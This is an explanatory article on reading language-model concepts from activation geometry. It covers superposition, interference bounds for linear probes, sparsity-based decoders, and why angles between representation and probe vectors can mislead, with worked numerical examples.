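# Reading a language model's concepts from geometry when concepts outnumber dimensions

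## Features, directions and readouts

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of d numbers called the activation vector, or activation. The layer's dimension, d, is often several thousand, and one can picture the activation as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with d axes. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers stand for, often using geometry. For example, they look for a direction that goes with "the text is in French" and another that goes with "the text is about an animal", then draw conclusions about the two concepts from the angle between the directions. Several well-known results of this kind depend on the assumption that the directions are at right angles, or at least that none of them is a linear combination of the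 others. Neither condition can hold exactly when a layer carries more concepts than it has dimensions.

The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so ⟨(1, 2), (3, −1)⟩ = 3 − 2 = 1. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle (orthogonal vectors), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Nonzero orthogonal vectors are always linearly independent, but independent vectors can meet at almost any angle. At most d vectors in a d-dimensional space can be linearly independent, so at most d nonzero vectors can be orthogonal to one another.

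A linear probe is a vector whose inner product with the activation, sometimes with a constant added, estimates a property of the text. To fit one, a researcher collects labeled texts (French or not French), records the model's activations on them, and searches for the vector whose estimates best match the labels.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meanings lie along directions is older than today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed gender vector separated both pairs. The evidence was less consistent than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one test of such analogies and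 less than 30% on a larger one. They credit *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) with spreading the name "linear representation hypothesis", and count 447 new papers using it in 2025, compared with two in 2022.

A concept is a property that a person can name. A feature is a property of the input whose value the model stores in its activations, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation h is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

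h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here m is the number of features, zᵢ is the value of feature i on the given text (1 or 0 for a yes-or-no property), and aᵢ is its representation vector, which the feature adds to the activation when present. In a real network the equation is at best approximate. The activation is linear in the feature values, but the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text, as Elhage and colleagues stress.

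Whether the equation fits also depends on what counts as a feature. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations distinguished "black stone" from "white stone" with 62 to 75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. Other concepts do not fit a single direction. In some language models, the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. Such cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature has its own direction, but not the weak form, that some features do. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that arguments about overlapping directions need only the weak form to hold for the features under study.

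### Adding features and reading them

The equation describes how features go into an activation. Getting them out again is a separate matter, though the literature often treats the two as one. Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations "make features 'linearly accessible'", meaning that the next layer can pick a feature out in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, quote this passage and pull its two halves apart. Linear representation is the equation above. Linear accessibility requires in addition that each feature have a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation stays within a small error of zᵢ. Putting the equation into that inner product gives

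⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + (the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all other features j)

The bracketed part is interference, which is what other active features add to one feature's readout. A good probe vector therefore has an inner product of about 1 with its own feature's representation vector and about 0 with the other features' vectors.

The representation vectors don't have to be orthogonal to one another for this. Suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), two vectors with a cosine of 0.6. The probe vector (1, −0.75) has inner product 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector, and (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so both features can be read without error. This is possible because the two representation vectors are linearly independent. Garg and colleagues draw a pair of this kind.

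Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that researchers used "linear representation" for three different findings: that word pairs such as "man" and "woman" all differ by vectors along one line, that a linear probe can measure a concept, and that adding a vector to the activation changes one concept in the output and leaves the others alone. Adding a vector, which researchers call steering, requires a representation vector, while measuring a concept requires a probe vector. A computer stores both as arrays of d numbers, so they are easy to mix up. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two change by different rules when the coordinates change, so comparing them requires choosing an inner product.

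### Three directions in a plane

The next example has three features but only two dimensions. The representation vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), to two decimals. Every pair has an inner product of −0.5. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement as a worked example, and small trained networks also learn this arrangement. Each vector is also its feature's probe vector, and every feature is either 0 or 1.

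| Active features | Activation | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 2 is active, the readout of feature 1 is −0.5, although the correct value is 0. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reduces the other's readout to half its correct value. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, leaving the same activation as a text with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two texts apart.

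Unlike with "cat" and "happy", choosing different probe vectors does not fix this. The three vectors add up to zero, so a₁ equals −(a₂ + a₃), and any probe vector that gives 0 on both a₂ and a₃ also gives 0 on a₁.

A nonlinear decoder does much better when the features are rare. If exactly one feature is on, it is enough to replace negative readouts with zero, as the common activation function ReLU does. Multiplying the three readouts by two thirds and then subtracting the smallest result from each recovers all three values exactly whenever at least one feature is off. If each feature is on in a tenth of all texts, independently of the others, all three are on together in one text in a thousand, and this second rule accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for two thirds of the variance, and making the features rarer does not raise that figure.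 Shi and colleagues derive a corresponding ceiling of one half for two features that point in opposite directions along a single line.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

The triangle is a small case of superposition, the storage of more recoverable features than there are dimensions, so that their directions must overlap. The features must be recoverable because any number of directions can be drawn in a plane, whether or not a decoder can tell the features apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines superposition as requiring that each feature's direction have a nonzero inner product with at least one other, and that a single decoder recover every feature up to a stated loss of variance. The paper calls superposition linear if a linear decoder is good enough and non-linear if only some other decoder is. At a permitted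 loss of 5%, the triangle with its one-in-ten features is non-linear.

Superposition is easily confused with polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated properties. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation at a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives the axes a special status. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would account for such a result, because some neurons have to serve several features when there are more features than neurons, but other explanations are possible.

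If feature 1 lies along the first axis of a two-neuron space and feature 2 along the second, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's value becomes 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂ and the second's 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂, so both neurons respond to both features and look polysemantic. The inner product of the two directions is still 0, a probe along either direction still reads its feature without interference, and rotating back restores the original arrangement exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that a definition of superposition should refer to feature directions and not to neurons. In the triangle, the cosines between directions stay at −0.5 under every rotation, and no rotation can give each of the three features its own axis because there are only two axes.

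Polysemantic neurons are thus weak evidence of superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from rotation, chance in training or a real shortage of dimensions. According to the forum post, superposition is probably behind a substantial share, though the post concedes that it has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model.

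### What the geometry is supposed to show

Researchers have hoped to read three kinds of relation between concepts from the directions.

One property we might read from geometry is whether two concepts are independent. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely and in isolation from each other. Language (English or French) and gender (male or female) are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because one word cannot make both changes. A right angle between their directions would ideally mark a causally separable pair, but this assumes an inner product under which all such pairs are orthogonal at once. No such inner product exists for three mutually separable concepts in a plane, because three nonzero orthogonal vectors must be linearly independent and a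 plane holds at most two linearly independent vectors.

Another is hierarchy. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the approach to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". On their account, the difference between the vectors for a narrower category and a broader one, such as "mammal" minus "animal", is orthogonal to the broader category's vector. They assume that a model can narrow "animal" to "mammal" without changing how strongly "animal" holds, and that the chosen inner product turns this independence into a right angle.

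The last is conjunction. An attribute, such as "can fly", is a yes-or-no concept that describes an object. If an object has the attribute exactly when its readout passes a threshold, the attribute defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats "bird" as the intersection of the half-spaces for "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". The construction assumes that each attribute has one threshold that separates the objects correctly. Linearly independent attribute directions guarantee its simplest form, in which every boundary passes through a common point. In the triangle, the three readouts always sum to zero, so no activation can pass three positive thresholds at once, and the region for "1 and 2 and 3" is empty.

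### Too many concepts, and concepts that occur together

When a model has more concepts than dimensions, their directions cannot all be orthogonal or linearly independent, even if the concepts are statistically unrelated. Reading one concept can therefore pick up interference from others. This interference can stay small, because high-dimensional spaces hold exponentially many almost orthogonal directions and a given text activates few features. Its size depends on the number k of features active at once. Garg and colleagues show that a linear readout that must work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly as k². For any one fixed set of active features, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a width proportional to k is enough with high probability.

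Concepts that occur together cause a second problem, which extra dimensions do not remove. Park and colleagues note that if French texts in the training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. A network may also learn partly aligned directions for concepts that occur together. In the small networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word occurrences, "December" contributes to the readout of "Christmas", and this interference usually makes the readout more accurate because the two words tend to appear in the same passages. The interference does not help with a text about Christmas in July, which is Vompa's example of a combination that someone reading activations would still want to recover.

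## How much interference a linear readout can tolerate

A small amount of interference does little harm. How large it can get depends on how much the feature directions overlap and how many features are active at once. Suppose every representation vector aᵢ has length 1 and also serves as its feature's probe vector. The readout of feature i is then its own value zᵢ plus interference, which is the sum of zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over the other active features j. The vectors are μ-incoherent if the cosine between any two of them has an absolute value smaller than μ.

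If all feature values lie between −1 and 1, each term in the sum has magnitude at most μ. At most k features are active, so the readout differs from the correct value by at most kμ. This bound covers the worst case, in which every active feature overlaps with feature i as much as possible and all their contributions to its readout have the same sign. This happens in the triangle, where two active features give the third an error of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

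### How wide the layer must be

A designer who wants every readout to be within ε of the correct value, for every combination of k active features, can therefore look for m directions whose cosines all stay below ε/k. Random directions will do if the layer is wide enough. Garg and colleagues set each coordinate of each vector to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. The cosine between two such vectors is then an average of d coin flips, and the probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of vectors, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). Putting μ = ε/k and allowing a failure probability of δ gives a sufficient width:

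d = (2k²/ε²) · (2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed number of active features, k, the number of features that a linear readout can handle grows exponentially with the width, d. Increasing k takes much more width than increasing m. Doubling k requires halving the typical cosine between random directions, which is 1/√d, so the width must quadruple.

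A width of order k² log m is enough, where "of order" leaves out a factor that depends only on the permitted error. The main theorem of Garg and colleagues is that the width cannot be much smaller. A linear readout that works for every combination needs a width of order at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k), whatever representation and probe vectors the designer chooses. The theorem requires the permitted error ε to exceed √5·k^1.5/√m. With a million features and a permitted error of 0.5, the theorem covers values of k up to 36.

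### A million features at width 4,096

In a layer of width 4,096, which is realistic for a language model, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs. The most extreme of that many draws from a bell curve lies about seven standard deviations from the mean, so the largest cosine should be about 0.11. The formula above gives a slightly higher figure, 0.125, as a ceiling that holds with 99% probability.

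With a largest cosine of 0.11, four active features can cause an error of at most 0.44, but five might cause 0.55, so incoherence guarantees an error below 0.5 only for up to four active features. This limit is pessimistic because it allows for one feature having several neighbors at the maximum cosine, but the true limit for random directions is not much higher, at most seven. On average, about nine of the million directions have a cosine above 0.067 with any given feature's direction. A text that activated eight of these nine, but not the feature itself, would produce a readout above 0.53.

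Choosing the directions more carefully would raise the guaranteed number of active features, but not enough to cover a text with a hundred of them. Shi and colleagues cite the Welch bound, under which some pair among m unit vectors in d dimensions must have a cosine of at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). Here that is 0.0156, so incoherence alone could not certify more than 32 active features for any arrangement of a million directions. Certifying 100 active features with random vectors would take a width of about 2.6 million, which is more than the one million dimensions needed to give each feature its own.

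### Why a near-identity matrix has high rank

The Welch bound limits what one can prove from the cosines between representation vectors. It doesn't imply that linear readouts fail, because the probe vectors may differ from the representation vectors, and then the angles between representation vectors reveal little about how well a readout can work. Garg and colleagues therefore had to work with the inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ between probes and representations. These form an m × m matrix M, whose row i lists how strongly probe i responds to each feature. For a good readout, M must be close to the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal, for each probe's response to its own feature, and zeros everywhere else.

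But the rank of M, which is the number of linearly independent rows it contains, is at most d, because every row comes from a probe vector with only d coordinates. The identity matrix has rank m, so the question is how closely a matrix of rank at most d can approximate it.

Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, gives a short answer in two steps. Take a symmetric matrix with n rows, ones on the diagonal and every other entry at most μ in size. Linear algebra assigns it n numbers called eigenvalues. They add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is n, and their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries, which is at most n + n(n − 1)μ². If the rank is d, at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. Squares are smallest when the total is spread evenly, so d numbers adding up to n have squares adding up to at least n²/d. Comparing the two sums gives

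d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)μ²)

For a million rows and μ = 0.1, this makes the rank at least 100. The estimate stops improving as n grows, because the right side never exceeds 1/μ² by much. Alon's second step fixes this by raising every entry to a power. Cubing keeps the diagonal entries at 1 and shrinks 0.1 to 0.001, so the first step shows that the cubed matrix has rank at least 500,000. If the original matrix has rank d, the cubed matrix has rank at most d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6, so d must be at least 144. With the power chosen to suit n and μ, the method shows that the rank is at least of order log n / (μ² log(1/μ)). For matrices that are not symmetric, the bound is weaker by only a factor of two.

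Applied to the whole of M, Alon's result yields only one probe that responds too strongly to one wrong feature. An error above ε requires k such features acting together. Garg and colleagues find them by applying Alon's result separately to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. If the layer is too narrow, each group contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k. These pairs form a graph in which each feature is a point and a line joins the two members of each pair. Every group of r points contains at least one line, so by a theorem of Turán the graph must have many lines. There are enough that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other features, and at least k of those responses have the same sign. A text that activates just those k features shifts the readout by more than k · ε/k = ε, which is more error than the designer allowed. *On the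 structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) outlines a similar graph argument for estimating how many large entries such a matrix must have.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a bound related to the first of Alon's steps. If each probe reads its own feature at full strength, the root mean square of all the other entries of M is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), whatever the representation and probe vectors. For a million features at width 4,096, this minimum is 0.01559, and random directions used as their own probes already give 0.01563. Clever design can therefore protect particular combinations of features, but it can hardly reduce the average interference between pairs.

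Borobia and colleagues also calculate, for a given set of directions, exactly how many features can be active at once while a linear readout with a threshold still detects each feature correctly. For each feature they search for a collision, in which a weighted average of activations with the feature equals a weighted average of activations without it, so no flat boundary can separate the two groups. In the triangle, a threshold of 0.25 works when at most two features are active, because the readout is at least 0.5 when the feature is present and at most 0 when it is absent. When all three are active, the activation is the same as that of an empty text, so the limit for the triangle is two.

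For random directions with twice as many features as dimensions, the computed collision point of the worst feature was 3.2 at width 50, 4.4 at width 100, 6.2 at width 200 and 8.9 at width 400. A value of 8.9 means that thresholds work for up to eight active features and that some feature becomes unreadable at nine. The collision point grows almost exactly as the square root of the width, as expected if the width must grow as k², where k is the number of active features. Small networks trained with a loss that heavily penalizes large errors did somewhat better, reaching 10.5 at width 400, but their percentage advantage shrank at each larger width.

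### Decoders that use sparsity

The k² law applies only to linear readouts. The activation contains enough information to recover many more active features, as work on compressed sensing showed in the 2000s. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them, provided most of the numbers are zero. One standard method, basis pursuit, finds the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones are with high probability, this method can recover every combination of k active features exactly with a width of order k log(m/k).

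In the triangle, for example, adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves the activation unchanged, so many lists of values fit any one activation. Among the lists without negative values, the one with the smallest total has at least one zero. The rule given earlier, which rescales the readouts and subtracts the smallest from each, finds this list. Unlike a linear readout, the rule gives each feature a value that depends on how its readout compares with the others.

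The exact number of active features this would allow at width 4,096 is uncertain. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses k ln(m/k) as its unit of width and notes that the right constant in front of it is not known in general. With a million features (m), k ln(m/k) reaches 4,096 at about 545 active features (k). If the true requirement were twice as large, the limit would be about 250. Both figures are far above the single digits that a linear readout can tolerate in the worst case when directions are random.

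For this result, the theory requires that different sparse combinations of features produce clearly different activations. It isn't enough for the directions to point well away from one another, as the triangle's do. Anyone applying compressed sensing to a trained network has to check that its directions meet this requirement.

### Typical texts and worst cases

A readout that must work for every combination of features must also work for combinations that no text ever produces. There are about 10¹²⁹ ways to choose 26 features out of a million, and a worst-case guarantee rules out a readout that fails on even one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Vompa uses a weaker requirement. It fixes the set of active features first, draws the directions at random independently of that set, and considers the probability that all m readouts are within ε of their correct values.

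The terms in the interference sum now have random signs and mostly cancel. Each has a variance of 1/d, so k of them together have a standard deviation of √(k/d) instead of growing in proportion to k. Ignoring other noise, Vompa proves that all the readouts are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

The number of active features is no longer squared in the formula. At width 4,096, with a million features, a permitted error of 0.5 and a success rate of 99%, the formula allows 26 active features, compared with the four that incoherence guarantees. The formula is conservative, since approximating the interference with a bell curve gives a failure rate of about 0.03% for 26 active features, well below the permitted 1%. Vompa checked this approximation in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The approximation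 was close to the measured failure rate when failures were rare.

The table applies the same approximation beyond 26. Every active feature has the value 1, and a false reading is a readout above 0.5 for an inactive feature.

| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | Expected false readings among a million features |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | practically 0 |
| 26 | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
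| 100 | 0.16 | 690 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 |

With 100 active features, a threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. An inactive feature exceeds this threshold about seven times in 10,000, but almost a million features are inactive. The readout would therefore flag about 690 inactive features along with nearly all of the 100 active ones.

Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the expected number of false readings to about four, but about three of the 100 active features go undetected. These figures assume that all active features have the same strength. If some had values of 0.3 or 0.4, a threshold of 0.7 would miss most of those weaker features. Vompa's guarantee for telling active from inactive features therefore depends on the value of the weakest active feature.

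These figures may not describe a real model well. They assume that the directions are random and that the features active on a text don't tend to lie near one another, but correlated features may well lie close together. Vompa calls the connection to how language models work speculative. I would not read 26 as an estimate for any particular model, but the gap between four and 26 shows how much a guarantee depends on whether it covers every combination or only most of them.

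### What a ReLU changes

The smallest example where the choice of decoder matters has two features and one dimension. Feature 1 adds 1 to the activation and feature 2 subtracts 1, so h = z₁ − z₂. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The activation is 1 when only feature 1 is present, −1 when only feature 2 is present, and 0 when both or neither are present.

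Shi and colleagues compare two decoders for this case. The best linear estimate of feature 1 is p + h/2, which reaches the ceiling of one half mentioned earlier. Rarity doesn't raise it, because feature 2 disturbs the estimate whenever it is present alone, and it is present as often as feature 1. The other decoder reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h), and it is wrong only when both features are present, which has probability p². The share of variance it explains is

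1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 89% when each feature appears in a tenth of texts and 99% when each appears in a hundredth. When each appears in more than a third of texts, the two features occur together so often that the linear estimate is better. A researcher who fitted only a linear probe to the rare features would get a mediocre score and might wrongly conclude that the layer hardly represents them.

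Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readout explains on average at most d/m of their variance. This limit is one half here, two thirds for the triangle, and 0.4% for a million features at width 4,096. Yet in the example with 100 active features, setting readouts above 0.7 to 1 and all others to 0 makes about seven mistakes per text, which amounts to explaining roughly 93% of the variance. The threshold uses the same inner products but removes the many small errors on inactive features, which remain in a linear estimate.

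This seems to contradict another result of Garg and colleagues, that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe hardly relaxes the worst-case bound. Their argument is for features that are either 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron computes σ(⟨b, h⟩ + c), where σ is an increasing function such as ReLU, and its output is positive exactly when the feature is present. Because σ never reverses the order of two numbers, the inner product ⟨b, h⟩ must already be higher on every text with the feature than on every text without it, so some threshold on the inner product separates the two groups. Garg and colleagues prove that using such a threshold also requires a width of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) to work for every combination of up to k features, as long as k is below √m.

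The two results are consistent because one measures worst-case success and the other measures an average. With h = z₁ − z₂, ReLU(h) detects feature 1 on exactly the same texts as the rule "h is above 0.5". Both are right on every text with at most one active feature, and both fail when two are active, so by the worst-case standard the layer supports one active feature with or without the ReLU. Explained variance is an average over texts, so a failure in one text in 10,000 barely lowers it, and the ReLU raises it by replacing a reading of −1 with the correct value of 0. The same difference between average and worst case explains why the threshold of 0.7 does well on typical sets of 100 features but fails on a set chosen to lie close to one inactive feature.

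The argument does not cover decoders that compare readouts with one another, because their output for a feature is not an increasing function of a single inner product. Vompa tested two such decoders on the open language model Qwen3-4B, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active units. Replacing the model's activations with those rebuilt by a standard autoencoder, which chooses its active units in one step, raised the model's prediction loss by 0.10. A version that picks one unit at a time, subtracts its contribution and then reads the remainder raised the loss by 0.04. A version that repeatedly corrects all units at once raised it by 0.10 after four rounds and by 0.13 after sixteen. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large values in the model's activations, which the one-at-a-time version removes before they distort the smaller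 ones. But each version also learned its own directions, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference.

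## Why angles between directions do not fix how concepts relate

A good linear readout needs each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors. This requirement does not determine the angle between two representation vectors or the angle between two probe vectors. Yet researchers usually measure one of these two angles to judge how similar two concepts are, and the cosines of the two angles can even have opposite signs.

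### Opposite answers for one pair of concepts

In the earlier example, the representation vectors of "cat" and "happy", (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have a cosine of 0.6. Their probe vectors, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), each have length 1.25 and have an inner product of −0.94, so their cosine is −0.94/1.56 = −0.6. Two researchers could therefore disagree about the concepts without either making a mistake. One who compared steering vectors would call them similar, and one who compared linear probes would call them opposed.

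The sign flips because the happy vector leans toward the cat vector, so the cat probe has to lean away from the happy vector to give 0 on "happy". In a plane, if two probes read two features exactly, the cosine between the probes is always the negative of the cosine between the features' representation vectors.

Even this rule fails if there is a third dimension that neither feature uses. Appending a 2 to both probe vectors gives (1, −0.75, 2) and (0, 1.25, 2). No readout changes, because both representation vectors have a 0 there, but the cosine between the probes rises from −0.6 to 0.55. Appending 2 to one and −2 to the other lowers it to −0.89. Real data usually narrow the choice of probes, because any noise along the third axis would affect these readouts and fitting would favor probes that avoid it. The angle between fitted probes therefore depends on the noise as well as on the two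 concepts.

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another that picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best probe vector is (1, −1), although the signal's representation vector is (1, 0). A surgeon who used large probe weights to locate the signal's source could cut the wrong tissue. They estimate the representation vector by multiplying the probe vector by the covariance matrix of the data. In one of their examples, the best probe is proportional to (1, 2), and the multiplication correctly returns a multiple of (1, 0). The estimate is reliable only if the readout is uncorrelated with everything else in the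 data.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how each addition moved an image classifier's activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept was closer to this movement than the weight vector of a classifier trained to detect the concept was. The weights were better at telling the two groups of images apart. They are therefore the better choice for detecting a concept, while the difference of means is better for finding what the concept adds to the activations.

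### One vector added to every feature

Garg and colleagues show how far angles can stray from what a readout needs. Their construction starts with a unit vector cᵢ for each feature and two further unit vectors, a* and b*, all nearly orthogonal to one another. It then adds a multiple of a* to every representation vector and the same multiple of b* to every probe vector:

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*  and  bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*

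Let λ = 3, and assume for now that the starting vectors are exactly orthogonal. Every aᵢ and bᵢ then has length √(1 + 9), or about 3.16. Two different representation vectors share the component 3a*, so their inner product is 9 and their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. The same values hold for two different probe vectors. A feature's own representation and probe vectors share only cᵢ, so their inner product is 1 and their cosine is 1/10 = 0.1, which is an angle of about 84 degrees.

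The readout is still perfect, because bᵢ has inner product 1 with aᵢ and 0 with any other aⱼ. The large shared parts don't affect these products, since they lie along a* for the concepts and b* for the probes. But by cosine, all the concepts look almost identical, and each probe looks unrelated to the concept it reads.

With more features than dimensions, the starting vectors can only be nearly orthogonal. Suppose all their cosines are smaller than μ in size. The interference between two features is then

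⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩ + 3⟨cᵢ, a*⟩ + 3⟨b*, cⱼ⟩ + 9⟨b*, a*⟩

which is less than (1 + 3 + 3 + 9)μ = 16μ. Keeping the original guarantee requires a μ that is 16 times smaller, and with random vectors that takes 256 times the width. The required width still grows as k² log m, only with a larger constant, which is all that Garg and colleagues set out to prove.

If a* and b* each get an axis of their own, on which no cᵢ has a component, the last three terms are 0 and the construction needs only two extra dimensions. A designer with enough spare axes could also vary the additions, making them similar for some concepts and opposite for others, and so produce almost any table of cosines between representation vectors without changing any readout.

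The table compares four arrangements, each of which reads both features without error.

| Arrangement | Cosine of the two representation vectors | Cosine of the two probe vectors | Cosine of a feature's own two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" and "happy" in a plane | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| The same, with a 2 appended to both probes | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Orthogonal vectors, 3a* added to representations only | 0.9 | 0 | 0.32 |
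| Orthogonal vectors, 3a* and 3b* added | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

### When lengths are close to 1

These arrangements need long vectors, and Garg and colleagues prove that limiting the lengths also limits the angles. Suppose no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and the readout is exact. A feature's representation and probe vectors then have an inner product of 1, so their cosine is at least 1/γ². Any other feature's representation vector is perpendicular to this probe. Because the first representation vector lies within a limited angle of the probe, the cosine between the two representation vectors is at most √(1 − 1/γ⁴). With γ = 1, each feature is represented and probed along a single direction, and different features are orthogonal, as in the familiar picture.

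However, the lengths have to be very close to 1. A limit of 1.01 allows a cosine of 0.2 between different features, and a limit of 1.05 allows 0.42. "Cat" and "happy" have a cosine of 0.6 with lengths of only 1.12, once the scale is split evenly between representation and probe vectors. Readout errors, which are unavoidable with more features than dimensions, loosen the bound further. Even with all lengths at most 1, the theorem allows cosines of about 0.55 between features if the permitted error is 0.1, and any angle if it is 0.5.

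A vector's length also depends on the units of the feature. Doubling a representation vector while halving both its feature's value and its probe vector changes neither the activation nor the product of the two vectors' lengths. For an exact probe, that product is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The assumption about lengths therefore amounts to assuming that each probe points in nearly the same direction as its representation vector. Vompa guarantees this by using the same unit vector for both, but in a trained model it has to be measured.

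### Whether subtracting the mean helps

If a trained model had a large shared vector, its activations would all point in nearly the same direction, which would be some evidence of the vector. In the construction with λ = 3, a text with 20 active features has a component of 60 along a*, while the cᵢ parts together have a length of about 4.5.

Activations in real language models cluster. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that 95% of a layer's activations typically fit within 1% to 33% of the sphere of possible directions. A natural response is to subtract the mean activation before measuring anything.

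Subtracting the mean activation shifts every activation by the same amount, so a feature that added cᵢ + 3a* before the shift still adds cᵢ + 3a* afterwards. The shared part disappears only if the feature values add up to the same total on every text, because their combined contribution along a* is then constant. If features are rare and independent and 20 are active on average, the number active has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the component along a* still has a standard deviation of about 13. The shift doesn't change a concept vector, because a concept vector is a difference of two means. *VASAE* (2026) omits the subtraction when training sparse autoencoders, on the grounds that the network's bias terms can represent any constant offset.

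One could instead subtract the average of the representation vectors from each vector. This removes 3a*, which every vector contains in the same amount, but the subtraction also introduces a pattern of its own into the cosines. For "cat" and "happy" the average is (0.8, 0.4), which leaves (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.4), with a cosine of −1. Any two different vectors would also give −1. With a long list of concepts this side effect is small, but the cosines still depend on which concepts are in the list. If all the concepts are animals, the subtraction also removes whatever animals have in common, which may be what the researcher wanted to find.

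### Encoder and decoder vectors in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders show both kinds of vector in trained models. Each latent has an encoder vector, whose inner product with the activation helps determine whether the latent switches on, and a decoder vector, which the latent adds to the rebuilt activation. Garg and colleagues note that the two often differ, which has caused confusion about which is the feature's "true" direction. They treat both as directions of the feature, with different roles.

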